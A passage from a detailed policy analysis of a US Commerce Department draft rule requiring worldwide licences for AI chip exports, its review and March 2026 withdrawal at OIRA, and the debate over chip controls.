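Measured this way, the draft's limit for small orders was more than twice the Diffusion Rule's, which was 26.9 million TPP a year, or 448 GB300s. The Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a whole country would have allowed about 13,000 GB300s.

These conversions assume that "GB300" means a single chip and that the draft's thresholds applied to GB300s. The press seems to have used the name for a single chip, but a GB300 is strictly a module with two AI chips and a general-purpose processor. If the draft counted modules, every figure in the table doubles. The second assumption is uncertain because Reuters wrote only of "chips". BIS had used TPP in its earlier controls and probably did so here, in which case someone converted TPP thresholds into the round numbers. A rule that counted chips would have become looser with every new generation, since 1,000 chips of a later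 model would do more work than 1,000 GB300s.

It is also uncertain whether the draft counted chips by installation, by company or by export. Reuters referred to "installations" of fewer than 1,000 and up to 200,000 chips, to "firms" that want up to 100,000, and to "exports" of 200,000 or more. Suppose a company wants 250,000 chips and divides them evenly between two sites. If the 200,000 threshold applied to each installation, both sites would fall below it and the company's government would owe no investment. If it applied to the company's total, the government would owe the investment however the chips were divided. The Diffusion Rule had prevented buyers from avoiding its thresholds by splitting orders, because it added up a buyer's purchases over time.

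The reports also leave unclear how the draft would have treated American cloud companies, which own many of the largest data centres abroad and had their own authorisation under the Diffusion Rule. Reuters described the requirement for assurances as applying to foreign firms. Bloomberg's "virtually all exports" would include chips that Microsoft ships to its own data centre in Frankfurt, but the reports do not establish whether Germany would have had to give assurances or invest because of those shipments.

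### What the draft left alone

Existing rules already prevented countries such as Russia from obtaining US AI chips, and the draft would not have changed that, Alper and Nellis reported. Its worldwide licence requirement would have applied to buyers everywhere else.

The draft also left China policy unchanged. In December 2025 the administration had agreed to let China receive Nvidia's second most advanced AI chips. Security requirements had since held up the shipments and might have led China to forgo the chips. In a separate January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved to case-by-case review of applications to export certain chips to China and Macau. One condition was a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, which an H100 meets but a GB300 far exceeds.

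If BIS had issued the draft alongside that policy, both a Chinese and a German company could have needed a licence for a chip of the H100's class. BIS would have reviewed the Chinese company's application case by case. The reports do not give the review policy for the German company's application. They also do not cover Chinese-owned companies in allied countries, whose licence applications faced a presumption of denial under the 2023 controls. The draft probably kept that presumption, since it was supposed to leave existing bans in place.

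Model weights were absent from the draft that Reuters saw, so that version contained no new general rule on them. Their absence doesn't show what would have happened to the Diffusion Rule's control on weights, which was still in the EAR. A new rule could have deleted that control or left it in place, unenforced.

### Three buyers in an allied country

An industry source told Axios that the draft was essentially "diffusion 2.0". The Commerce Department denied any similarity, calling the Biden framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Which of them was closer to the truth depends on the buyer, as three hypothetical examples show.

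A university wants 800 GB300s, a cloud company wants 60,000, and a developer of very large data centres wants 250,000. All three are domestically owned, have not bought AI chips before and plan to use the chips in their own country.

The Diffusion Rule also treated buyers differently by country. Germany was one of its 18 close partners. Poland and Israel resented being left out, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. The table therefore lists the rule's requirements separately for Germany and Poland, as they would have applied if BIS had enforced it.

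| System | 800 chips | 60,000 chips | 250,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls of 2023, either country | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Diffusion Rule, Germany | No licence; buyer signs a certificate | No licence; certificate also goes to BIS | No licence; certificate also goes to BIS |
| Diffusion Rule, Poland | Licence, with presumption of approval within the national quota | Possible from October 2026, with a national authorisation | Not possible before 2028 |
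| Draft, either country | Licence after a simple review, or exemption with monitoring and software | Clearance, then a licence; government assurances (Reuters); possible site visit (Bloomberg) | Clearance, then a licence; US investment and security commitments (Bloomberg) or one of the two (Reuters) |
| Cannot be determined for the draft | What the software blocks; what the exporter monitors | Review policy; whether one assurance covers all buyers | Investment ratio; whether two smaller sites avoid the condition |

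The top row is short because neither Germany nor Poland was on the 2023 list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had drawn that list from three country groups in the Export Administration Regulations, leaving out any country that also belonged to one of two groups of close partners. All three buyers could have ordered on the top row's terms in early 2026, while BIS was not enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

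The draft would have been slightly worse for the university in Germany than the Diffusion Rule, which required it to sign a certificate. Under the draft, the university would have had to either submit an application or accept permanent restrictions on its equipment. If its researchers wanted to connect the chips to a cluster at another university, it would have had to apply.

In Poland the comparison is closer. Eight hundred GB300s come to 48 million TPP, well above the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, so the university would have needed a licence under that rule too. Its order would have used about 6 per cent of Poland's quota. It could have avoided this by buying 400 chips in December and 400 in January, because the exception's limit applied to each calendar year. An order of 800 H100s would have fallen within the exception without being split. For the university, the draft's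 simple review might have been no worse than the Diffusion Rule's licence, and the draft's exemption could have been better than that licence.

In Germany, where the Diffusion Rule had allowed unlimited purchases, the draft would have been a serious obstacle for the cloud company. The company would have needed clearance, a licence and, if Reuters' document was right, a promise from the German government. None of the reports gives a time limit for any of these steps. Axios' *Nvidia and AMD chips could be subject to U.S. approvals* made the sensible point that chip makers would probably welcome a system that approved applications quickly and might oppose a slow one. Investors did not seem alarmed. Nvidia's shares fell at first on the news but closed 0.2 per cent up, and AMD's closed 1.3 per cent down.

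The same company in Poland could not have bought 60,000 GB300s under the Diffusion Rule in March 2026. The order amounts to 3,600 million TPP, more than twice the national quota even if that quota had already been doubled. An approved company had a separate limit, which was 1,899 million TPP in the first quarter of 2026 and would not have passed 3,600 million until the fourth. The draft had no reported quotas, so the Polish company could have applied for the whole order at once, though BIS might not have granted it. For this buyer, the draft would have been looser than the Diffusion Rule if BIS presumed approval, but in effect a ban if it presumed denial.

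The two rules differed most for data-centre developers. A German developer could have bought 250,000 GB300s under the Diffusion Rule without a licence. Under the draft it would have depended on its government, which might have had to arrange an investment in the United States to secure one private company's order. Soliman estimates that the chips would need half a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, so a requirement to match that capacity would mean building another half a gigawatt in the United States. A government with a large sovereign wealth fund, like the UAE's, could have paid for this itself. Others would have had to find private investors or persuade the developer to build in the United States as well.

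Under the Diffusion Rule, a Polish developer could not have obtained 250,000 GB300s, because even the 2027 limit would have allowed an approved company only about 84,000. The draft would have made the purchase possible, on terms that the Polish and American governments still had to negotiate.

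## How the draft went into review and was withdrawn

Before publishing the draft, BIS had to send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of about 50 specialists in the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OIRA collects the views of other departments and decides whether a rule may go ahead.

### Review under Executive Order 12866

*Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton issued in 1993, sets out the review procedure. It exempts rules about military and foreign affairs, but not rules on the export of non-defence goods. AI chips are commercial products, so BIS has to submit its rules on them for review.

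OIRA reviews only "significant" rules, which are those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, conflict with another agency's plans, or raise new legal or policy questions. A worldwide licence for AI chips would probably have met all three tests. In the 2025 regulatory agenda, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security classed the planned replacement as "Other Significant", a category below the rules with the largest economic effects. For rules in the top category, an agency must quantify the costs and benefits as far as it can and explain why it rejected the alternatives. Other significant rules need only a simpler assessment. OIRA makes the final decision on the category, and it is not clear which one it applied to the draft.

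The agency sends OIRA the text of the rule and an explanation of why it is necessary. OIRA then coordinates the review by other departments. None of the press reports lists the departments that received this draft, but Baker Botts had earlier assumed that State and Defense were taking part in talks on the replacement. If departments cannot agree and OIRA cannot settle the matter, the head of an agency involved can ask the president to decide. The agency may not publish the rule until OIRA clears it or the time for review runs out.

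Outsiders can follow very little of the review. OIRA treats a draft under review as deliberative and does not release it, according to its guide *Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. The public can see an entry on Reginfo.gov. The site's *Executive Order Review Search Results* page gives each rule's title, agency, identification number, date of receipt and status, and adds the end date and outcome when the review ends. The list of pending reviews had 173 entries in autumn 2026.

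OIRA also has to log its contacts with people outside the executive branch. If Nvidia had asked for a meeting about the draft, OIRA would have posted the date and the attendees' names on the website. But the requirement does not cover conversations within the government, so an objection from a White House adviser or another department would have left no public record.

### How a review can end

Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* lists four possible outcomes of a review. OIRA can approve the draft as it stands, approve it with changes (the most common outcome), or return it to the agency. The agency can also withdraw the draft.

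An agency may withdraw a draft at any point in OIRA's review, and can then drop it or resubmit it after further work. Neither the agency nor OIRA has to explain a withdrawal, but when OIRA returns a draft, it must give its reasons in a public letter. It may have found the analysis inadequate, for example, or the rule inconsistent with the president's policies. In its guide, OIRA advises people with questions about a withdrawal to contact the agency.

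A withdrawal is formally the agency's own decision, but it can also be a way to end a review that someone else wants to end, so it does not prove that the agency changed its mind. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Transparency Withdrawn*, a critique by a group that favours stronger regulation, objected in 2013 that OIRA was using withdrawals to end long-overdue reviews. Its examples included a draft rule on rear-view cameras in cars, which the road safety agency withdrew after 583 days, and a list of chemicals of concern, which the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew after 1,214 days. The group had an interest in both rules, and the dates alone do not prove that OIRA made the agencies withdraw them.

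Agencies also withdraw drafts for reasons that have little to do with the content. Chemical Facility Security News (2025), a blog on security rules for chemical plants, searched Reginfo.gov and found that agencies withdrew 15 documents from review between 7 and 16 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its explanation, that the administration was clearing out rules its successor would block, is a guess, because Reginfo.gov does not publish reasons for withdrawals.

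### From 26 February to 14 March 2026

The draft that left the Commerce Department was BIS's sixth version. Axios reported that a draft cannot leave the department without Secretary Lutnick's signature, so he had presumably approved this one, at least for review.

OIRA received the draft on Thursday 26 February and listed it as pending. The title, "AI Action Plan Implementation", mentioned neither chips nor exports, and the entry attracted little attention. Chemical Facility Security News noticed it the next day and recognised it as a continuation of the Diffusion Rule under a new name, but did not know the draft's terms.

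A week later, on 5 March, Bloomberg reported what the draft contained, and Reuters and Axios followed with more details. The Commerce Department's statement on X that day referred to "internal government discussions", and an administration official told Axios that the draft was a "very, very early set of ideas". But the draft was a complete regulation, in its sixth version, and had already gone to OIRA for formal review as a final rule. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's position.

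According to a source cited by Axios, OMB had until 12 March to send back the results of the interagency review. Other departments would therefore have had to comment within two weeks of OIRA receiving the draft. It is not known whether they all did, or what they wrote.

On Friday 13 March the entry on the website changed to list the review as "concluded" and the outcome as "withdrawn", with no other details, Bloomberg Government reported. Freifeld noted in an early version of the Reuters story that the posting contained no reason for the withdrawal and that a Commerce Department spokesperson had not immediately replied to questions.

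Some accounts of the withdrawal are dated 14 March but describe the same event. Bloomberg Government's article is time-stamped 12:01 a.m. UTC on 14 March, which was 8:01 p.m. on 13 March in Washington. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) appeared on Saturday 14 March and dated OIRA's notice to 13 March.

The only official comment came later on Friday, from an unnamed US official. "This supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft," the official told Reuters, adding that all the discussions reported earlier had been "preliminary", according to a fuller version of Freifeld's story. Bloomberg Government attributed much the same comment to a Trump administration official, possibly the same person.

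The statement is true in a narrow sense, since every regulation is a draft until the agency issues it, but it does not explain why BIS withdrew this one two weeks after submitting it. It also leaves the plan's future unclear. "Remains a draft" could mean that BIS was still working on the text or only that the text had never become law, though an official who wanted to announce the end of the plan could have said so directly.

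### The identification number

Each planned regulation in the government's agenda has a Regulation Identifier Number (RIN), which lets the public follow it across documents even if its title changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the Diffusion Rule's number as 0694-AJ90 in its invitation to a public briefing on the rule in January 2025. The Federal Register's record of the rule links the same number to the 2025 agenda entry for the rescission, which shows that BIS planned to rescind the rule under the number it had used to create it.

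The evidence that the 2026 draft shared the number is less direct. It comes from Chemical Facility Security News, which matched OIRA's notice to the agenda entry for the Diffusion Rule and quoted the entry's abstract. The match is convincing because the abstract describes both a partial rescission and a new framework for American AI technology abroad, and press reports describe the draft as a replacement for the Diffusion Rule.

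BIS filed the draft under the Diffusion Rule's number, 0694-AJ90, although it could have assigned a new one, as it did for its January 2026 rule on chips for China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which is numbered 0694-AK43. This suggests that BIS saw the draft as the next stage of the Diffusion Rule's rulemaking, in which it would replace parts of the old rule with the new system. That fits the Commerce Department's promise of a replacement. It does not settle whether the draft was "diffusion 2.0", because an agency can use the same number to continue a policy or to reverse it.

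The shared number may also explain why BIS could submit the draft as a final rule. An agency normally issues a final rule after considering public comments on an earlier version. BIS had published the Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule and received 67 comments on it by mid-May 2025. It could have treated those comments as the consultation for the replacement, although the commenters had not seen the new terms and could not have objected to, for example, a requirement to invest in American data centres. Export rules are exempt from the usual duty to consult, so BIS probably did not need this argument, but it would have been useful.

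Before the February draft, BIS had sent OIRA another document in this rulemaking, a notice rescinding the Diffusion Rule. OIRA received it on 7 May 2025, six days before the public announcement, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Diffusion Rule Recision to OMB* (2025). This was presumably the rescission that Tim Mooney of BIS said in June was going through a second round of clearance. BIS never published the notice, and it is unclear how the review ended.

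Neither submission had any effect on the law. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, said in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that it was not aware that the Commerce Department had taken any of the steps necessary to rescind and replace the rule. The GAO was referring to the formal rulemaking procedure, such as publishing a proposal for comment, and sending a confidential draft from one part of the government to another is not part of that. It also relied on a letter that the department wrote on 30 January, four weeks before OIRA received the February draft.

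### Whether the text has to be disclosed

Withdrawing a draft does not in itself oblige anyone to release it. Under Executive Order 12866, OIRA has to make public the documents it exchanged with the agency only after the agency has issued the rule or "has announced its decision not to publish or issue" it.

If BIS had announced that it was abandoning the draft, the order would have required OIRA to release the papers from the review, which should include the 129-page text. The official instead described the rule as still a draft, which did not trigger that requirement. There is no evidence that the official chose this wording to prevent the release, and an official speaking to reporters on a Friday evening may well not have been thinking about disclosure rules.

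OIRA's own guide is narrower than the order. It provides for the release of only "certain documents", and only after a rule has appeared in the Federal Register. It does not mention withdrawn rules. Someone who wanted the draft could cite the order's broader wording but could not sue under it, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that rescinded the Diffusion Rule. But that rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has an identification number, 0694-AK50, that differs from the March draft's. OIRA must disclose the papers on the rule that the agency issued, so BIS could argue that the March draft belonged to a separate rulemaking and that publishing the November rule did not require OIRA to release it.

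### Fifteen days in review

The draft spent 15 days at OIRA, from 26 February to 13 March. How short that was depends on which time limit applied. The executive order sets two limits for proposed and final rules, and E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda* reports that an OMB memo of October 2025 added shorter ones for rules that cut regulation.

| Kind of draft | Limit on OIRA's review |
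|---|---|
| Most proposed and final rules | 90 days |
| Drafts OIRA has reviewed before, with no material change since | 45 days |
| Deregulatory actions | 28 days |
| Repeals of "facially unlawful" rules | 14 days |

Under the order, the director of OMB can extend a review once, by up to 30 days, and the head of the agency can extend it indefinitely. The order sets no minimum length for a review.

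The 90-day limit most likely applied, because the draft would have created a new worldwide licensing system. OIRA had already received the rescission notice in 2025, but the 45-day limit did not apply because the draft's new thresholds and conditions were surely a material change. BIS could have tried to get the 28-day limit by presenting the draft as deregulation, since it removed parts of the Diffusion Rule. Epstein Becker Green's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation* describes that limit as "presumptive", so OIRA could presumably have taken longer even then.

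The deadline of 12 March fell 14 days after submission, which matches the shortest limit in the table. This is probably a coincidence, because the administration had attacked the Diffusion Rule as burdensome and bad for diplomacy, not as unlawful, and two weeks is a natural period for other departments to comment. It was still a short time to review a 129-page regulation affecting buyers in almost every country.

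BIS withdrew the draft about a sixth of the way into the 90 days allowed for review. Critics believed agencies had withdrawn drafts in 2013 to keep reviews from running past the deadline, but BIS had no need to do so because this review was not overdue. If BIS had only wanted more time, Lutnick could have extended the review and left the draft at OIRA. BIS or someone above it evidently preferred to take the draft out of the process altogether.

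The timing reveals less about why BIS withdrew the draft. The withdrawal came one day after the deadline, as one would expect if other departments had raised serious objections. But it also came eight days after the leak, and a White House official had disowned the draft in the press before the deadline. BIS may equally have wanted to prepare a seventh version. Chemical Facility Security News said it did not know why BIS had acted, but expected a revised rule "sooner rather than later" because the AI Action Plan was central to the administration's agenda. BIS took another eight months to publish a rule rescinding the Diffusion Rule.

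## Explanations for the withdrawal and the dispute over worldwide licensing

Reuters and Bloomberg reported the draft's withdrawal without naming anyone who had stopped it, and later reporting has not named anyone either. A long Bloomberg investigation of BIS in April 2026, which TTNews ran as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, mentioned the withdrawal only in passing. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, November 2026) drew on six high-level sources to describe the administration's infighting over chip exports but did not mention the March draft. Four explanations are in circulation, and more than one may be true.

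### Who might have stopped the draft

Opposition inside the White House is the explanation with the most direct evidence. After the leak, a White House official told Axios that the draft conflicted with Trump's statements on export controls and with the administration's push to export American AI. The White House had taken this position before. David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted in May 2025 that "the AI diffusion rule must go" (Klimasinska, *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says*, 2025). That September, he urged Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chip makers serve American customers before selling abroad (Akin Gump, *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act*, 2025). None of these reports connects Sacks with the withdrawal in March.

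Trump's position was less clear than the official suggested. In the same article, Axios wrote that Trump saw chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries and would probably want some control over each country's access. A worldwide licence requirement would have given him that control. The official may therefore have objected more to particular terms, or to headlines comparing Trump with Biden, than to worldwide licensing itself.

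A former official told Freifeld of Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration on how to dominate AI worldwide while protecting national security. This was an inference, and Reuters did not report that the former official had first-hand knowledge. But the division was visible, since the White House official disowned a draft that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had presumably signed. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) also attributes the withdrawal to internal bargaining, but its account of the draft relies on the same American press reports, so it adds little independent support.

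It is harder to say who was on which side. According to Caputo and Curi, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, resisted action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China in May, August and November 2026, despite pressure from other senior officials. The Commerce Department denied part of this account. If the account is right, the two men whose department drafted a worldwide licence requirement were also reluctant to act against suspected smuggling. Lutnick may have valued the draft mainly as a way to make deals, or the later measures may have worried him because he thought they would start a trade war with China, as he reportedly warned.

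Industry pressure is a plausible explanation for the withdrawal, but it is poorly documented. An industry source described the draft to Axios as "diffusion 2.0", and people familiar with it told Freifeld that it seemed "quite burdensome". Nvidia had called the earlier Diffusion Rule a "sweeping overreach" and welcomed its end, according to the news site MeriTalk. Nvidia and AMD did not immediately respond to Reuters or Axios about the draft, and neither outlet reported that the companies had lobbied against it. The companies may not have needed to lobby, because the White House already shared many of their arguments.

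The administration also faced little pressure from the stock market. On 5 March Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 1.9 per cent and AMD's by 2.3 per cent, according to Capacity's *Washington* (2026), a data-centre trade press article. By the close, Nvidia had recovered all of its loss and AMD about half. Chip shares often move that much in a day without any US policy news.

The most mundane explanation is that BIS withdrew the draft to revise it. BIS had already written six versions, and TTNews reported in April that the administration was still considering how to create a more formal approach to chip exports. However, Eastland (2026), in *US withdraws draft rule calling for global AI chip permits*, called the proposal "now-abandoned". The months without a new version do not settle whether BIS had abandoned the rule, because it was short of people to write one. Turnover among its rulemaking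 and licensing staff had reached nearly 20 per cent within a year.

The war in Iran, which began two days after OIRA received the draft, also occupied senior officials. That would explain a stalled review better than a withdrawal, since officials with no time for the draft could have left it at OIRA.

Most likely, people in the White House objected and BIS withdrew the draft before anyone had decided whether to rewrite it or drop it. This would explain why the withdrawal was so quick and why the official insisted that the rule "remains a draft". It is still a guess, since nobody involved has described the decision on the record.

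On 16 March, three days after the withdrawal, the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose packages of American AI technology for export, Fudan University noted. The timing fits the theory that the White House wanted to promote exports rather than restrict them, but the department had been working on the export programme since Trump's executive order of July 2025 and would probably have launched it that spring whatever happened to the draft.

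### The Commerce Department's statement of 5 March

On the day of the leak, the Commerce Department posted a statement on X that seemed to both deny and confirm the story. The statement, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, rejected a return to the "burdensome" Diffusion Rule but confirmed the talks on formalising the Gulf approach.

The department could reject the Diffusion Rule and still plan a worldwide licence requirement if "the Diffusion Rule" meant Biden's particular system of country groups and quotas. The draft had no reported quotas, and it would have put Germany and Poland under the same conditions. To apply the Gulf approach elsewhere, the department would first have had to require licences there. It did not deny the main point of the press reports, that close allies would need licences.

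The word "burdensome" is harder to defend. Tom's Hardware wrote that some of the reported terms would be even more burdensome than the Diffusion Rule, and for buyers in the 18 close partner countries this is clearly right. The draft's length of 129 pages is weak evidence either way, because the Diffusion Rule's 41 pages in the Federal Register were printed in three narrow columns of small type.

The department and the White House official who criticised its draft both wanted other countries to use American AI. The department said it was promoting "secure exports of the American tech stack", while the official complained that the draft did not encourage exports of "the American AI stack". They disagreed about whether a government licence would help or hinder those exports.

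### Tracking chips and catching smugglers

The first security argument for a worldwide licence is that exporters would have to tell BIS who is buying the chips, how many and for what purpose. BIS could then refuse a suspicious order, attach conditions or visit the site later. If the buyer's country has no licence requirement, BIS has no application to examine. If BIS extends the requirement only to countries where smugglers are active, they can move to another country.

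Saif Khan was a national security official under Biden before he joined the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. He told Alper and Nellis that the rule could help address the diversion of chips to China and make building the most powerful AI supercomputers more secure. But he called the licence requirements "overly broad, applying globally", and feared that the Trump administration would use them "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

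Khan probably did not object to worldwide rules in principle, since he had served in the administration that wrote the Diffusion Rule, which also applied worldwide but mostly exempted close allies. Requiring a licence for every German or Japanese order adds little security if few chips leak from those countries, and BIS still has to read the applications.

Diversion soon drew more attention. In the week after the withdrawal, the Justice Department charged three men tied to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including one of its co-founders, in a smuggling case, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). The criminal case, not the draft rule, prompted Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, to ask Lutnick to investigate whether remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had misled officials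 into licensing chip sales to China.

The case strengthens the view that smuggling is a serious business, which BIS could investigate more easily with a record of every large order. But it does not settle the argument over licences, because people prepared to break export law may also lie on a licence application. To catch them, BIS has to check what happens after delivery. According to Fudan University, Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writing about sales to China, pointed out that BIS has difficulty verifying where chips go and how buyers use them.

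BIS was also trying to do more work with fewer people. Its headcount had fallen by 101, or 19 per cent, since 2024, TTNews reported. Congress had given it a 23 per cent larger budget for 2026, but most of the new money was for hundreds of enforcement jobs. Those recruits could have inspected data centres under the draft, but they would not have shortened the queue for licences.

BIS issued a narrower rule in November 2026. It added licence requirements for five countries with a risk of diversion and for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

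### Investment and bargaining power

The draft would also have helped Trump attract investment in the United States, one of his main priorities. Alper and Nellis wrote that it would give the administration "ample leverage" to negotiate investments as it decided how many chips each country could have. The Gulf agreements had already shown that rich governments would pay for access.

Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of BIS's under secretary in Trump's first term, defended that model. She has known Kessler for more than a decade and praised him for replacing Biden's national quotas with confidential, case-by-case licence conditions like those for Saudi Arabia and the UAE. She told Bloomberg that the change had "threaded the needle in such a beautiful way". She considered the conditions more stringent than quotas, but outsiders cannot check this because the conditions are confidential.

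Tom's Hardware described the Emirati terms as a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar spent on AI at home, and objected that applying them elsewhere would make chips twice as expensive for companies there. This confuses an investment with a fee. A company that spends $1 billion on a data centre at home and another $1 billion on one in Texas has to raise twice as much money, but it also owns two data centres. If the one in Texas earns 8 per cent a year and the money could have earned 10 per cent elsewhere, the condition costs the company $20 million a year. But if a company can't raise the second billion, the condition effectively bans it from buying the chips.

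Khan's worry about leverage over allies is more persuasive. Under the draft, if the European Union and the United States were in a dispute over tariffs while a German cloud company was waiting for a licence for 60,000 chips, US officials could have delayed the licence until the EU gave way. The company could not have known whether the delay was about security. The draft would not have forced officials to do this, but nothing in the reported terms would have stopped them.

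Trade talks had already affected BIS's rules. In autumn 2025 Kessler championed a rule against subsidiaries of sanctioned companies. Days later China announced limits on American access to rare earth magnets, citing the rule as one reason, and the administration soon suspended the rule as part of a one-year trade truce. Career staff had warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to implement, according to TTNews, although a person familiar with BIS's operations disputed that. Suspending the rule for a trade deal gave US trading partners reason to suspect that other security rules were negotiable too.

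One argument for the draft is that Washington was bargaining over chips anyway, and published thresholds would at least have let buyers predict roughly when to expect a demand for investment, which they could not do under the secret Gulf terms. This is only a modest point in the draft's favor, because the press reported no limit on how much the administration could ask for.

### Delay and paperwork

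Exporters had practical reasons to fear a worldwide licensing requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, complained to the Commerce Department that even licences for exports to allies were taking too long. According to figures it collected from its members, licences for chip exports to countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. BIS's average in the 2023 fiscal year was 38 days, TTNews reported.

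The 38-day average covers all of BIS's licences, nearly 38,000 applications in every industry, while the 76-day average covers only chips. The person familiar with BIS's operations added that chip exports to allies need a licence only if the product could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. Such applications should take longer than average, so an ordinary order from a Japanese university might have gone through faster than these under the draft.

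BIS also processed about 25 per cent fewer licences in 2025 than the year before. The same person attributed this partly to a 15 per cent drop in applications and a 43-day government shutdown. Together these could account for the decline, since 85 per cent as many applications and 88 per cent as much working time would yield about 75 per cent as many licences. But the shutdown came in October and November, so it cannot explain slow licensing in the first half of the year. In early 2025 licensing officers were told to suspend all processing, and the pause lasted for months.

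Kessler seems to have caused some of the delay. Several people told Bloomberg that he insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, whereas his predecessors rarely dealt with individual applications. When companies complained, Kessler told them to call him, which might work for Nvidia but is not much help to a small distributor. White House spokesman Kush Desai defended the closer scrutiny and said that the days of "rubberstamping" were over.

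Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the House committee that oversees export controls, blamed BIS's problems on its leaders' "baseless distrust" of career staff. Like the two senators, she was not commenting on the draft, but her criticism matters for any worldwide licensing system, which would depend on experienced officials who can tell a routine order from a suspicious one. BIS aimed to hire 100 more people by July, but it would still have had to train them while handling the extra clearance step that the draft required before licensing each larger order.

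Licensing can help exporters if it replaces uncertainty with a quick and final answer, but exporters had little reason to expect one given BIS's record in 2025.

### Reactions abroad

Neither Reuters nor Axios quoted an allied government in its reports on the draft. The foreign objections on record come mainly from the trade press and academics. Capacity pointed to a contradiction in many national AI programmes, which aim to reduce dependence on foreign technology but rely on Nvidia's chips. Under the draft, a government would have needed Washington's approval to equip a data centre meant to make it more independent. Capacity added that American cloud companies would also have needed licences for their foreign data centres, and that all developers would have had to allow for the review in their construction schedules.

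Fudan University, in Shanghai, objected more strongly. It argued that inspections and compulsory disclosure would turn data centres in Europe and Southeast Asia into something like American enclaves. It gave the example of the British company Nscale, which planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. Nscale could have lost its customers' trust if it disclosed their identities, or its supply of chips if it refused. Fudan has an obvious interest in presenting American technology as a threat to sovereignty, but cloud customers do care about confidentiality. A bank in Frankfurt might well hesitate to use a data centre that must describe the bank's business to a foreign government.

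The example is weaker on the investment condition. According to Tom's Hardware, the threshold of 200,000 chips applied to a single operator in a single country, so a company that spread that many chips across several countries might never have reached it.

### The risk of pushing buyers towards Huawei

TechCrunch's *US reportedly considering sweeping new chip export controls* warned that the plan could backfire by pushing international buyers towards non-US suppliers. Seven Republican senators had made the same argument against the Diffusion Rule in 2025, and Huawei was the most likely beneficiary. The argument applies even if Washington refuses no licences, since a government planning ten years of data centres might prefer a slower chip that it could be sure of getting. A speaker quoted by MeriTalk had asked members of Congress how a country could rely on suppliers for critical infrastructure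 without being confident that they would deliver.

Huang also argued that selling China less powerful American chips would keep it dependent on the United States and discourage it from developing its own. Caputo and Curi reported that Trump and Lutnick largely accepted this argument. If they did, it is odd that Lutnick's department proposed new obstacles for allies, who already had more reason than China to buy American chips.

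One reply is that buyers had few good alternatives to Nvidia in 2026. Capacity, though critical of the draft, called Nvidia's processors irreplaceable "for the time being". A two-month delay would not send many customers to Huawei unless it could deliver enough chips of similar quality sooner. The other reply is that BIS's May 2025 guidance threatened users of Huawei's Ascend chips with enforcement action, as the law firm O'Melveny noted. A German company that bought Ascend chips to avoid waiting for an American licence could therefore still have faced enforcement by BIS.

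That threat works best against companies that do business in the United States or need American technology for something else. It would matter less to a state-owned firm with no American business, and it does not stop a government from funding its own chip industry. Nvidia was therefore unlikely to lose many customers in the first year of a worldwide licence, but there was a risk that buyers would spend the following years looking for ways to avoid needing one.

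## The export rules in force after the withdrawal

The withdrawal changed no legal requirement. A draft rule under review at OIRA is not binding, so the same exports required a licence on 14 March 2026 as on 12 March.

The existing requirements were hard to work out. Exporters had to combine the 2023 controls, the Diffusion Rule's provisions in the EAR and a January 2026 rule on chips for China. BIS enforced only some of these requirements, and for more than a year it left exporters to infer which ones.

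### The Diffusion Rule without enforcement

In June 2026, more than a year after BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, the government's online edition of the regulations (eCFR, *§ 742.6 Regional stability*) still required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to "any destination worldwide". It also still contained the national quotas and the control on model weights. Anyone who read only the regulations would have concluded that a shipment of these chips to Warsaw needed a licence and counted towards Poland's quota.

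Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO in November 2025 whether BIS could set a regulation aside in this way. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before the rule can take effect. On 12 May 2026 the GAO decided that the policy of non-enforcement was a rule, because it was final, applied to every exporter and removed obligations in practice. BIS had not sent the policy to Congress. The GAO also decided that the planned rescission was not yet a rule, because BIS had only announced it.

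The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion over enforcement. The GAO had accepted a similar argument in 2024 about the Education Department's one-year suspension of penalties for missed student loan payments. But borrowers still owed the money and the interest, whereas BIS was acting as if the Diffusion Rule no longer existed. The Commerce Department also weakened its case by telling the GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

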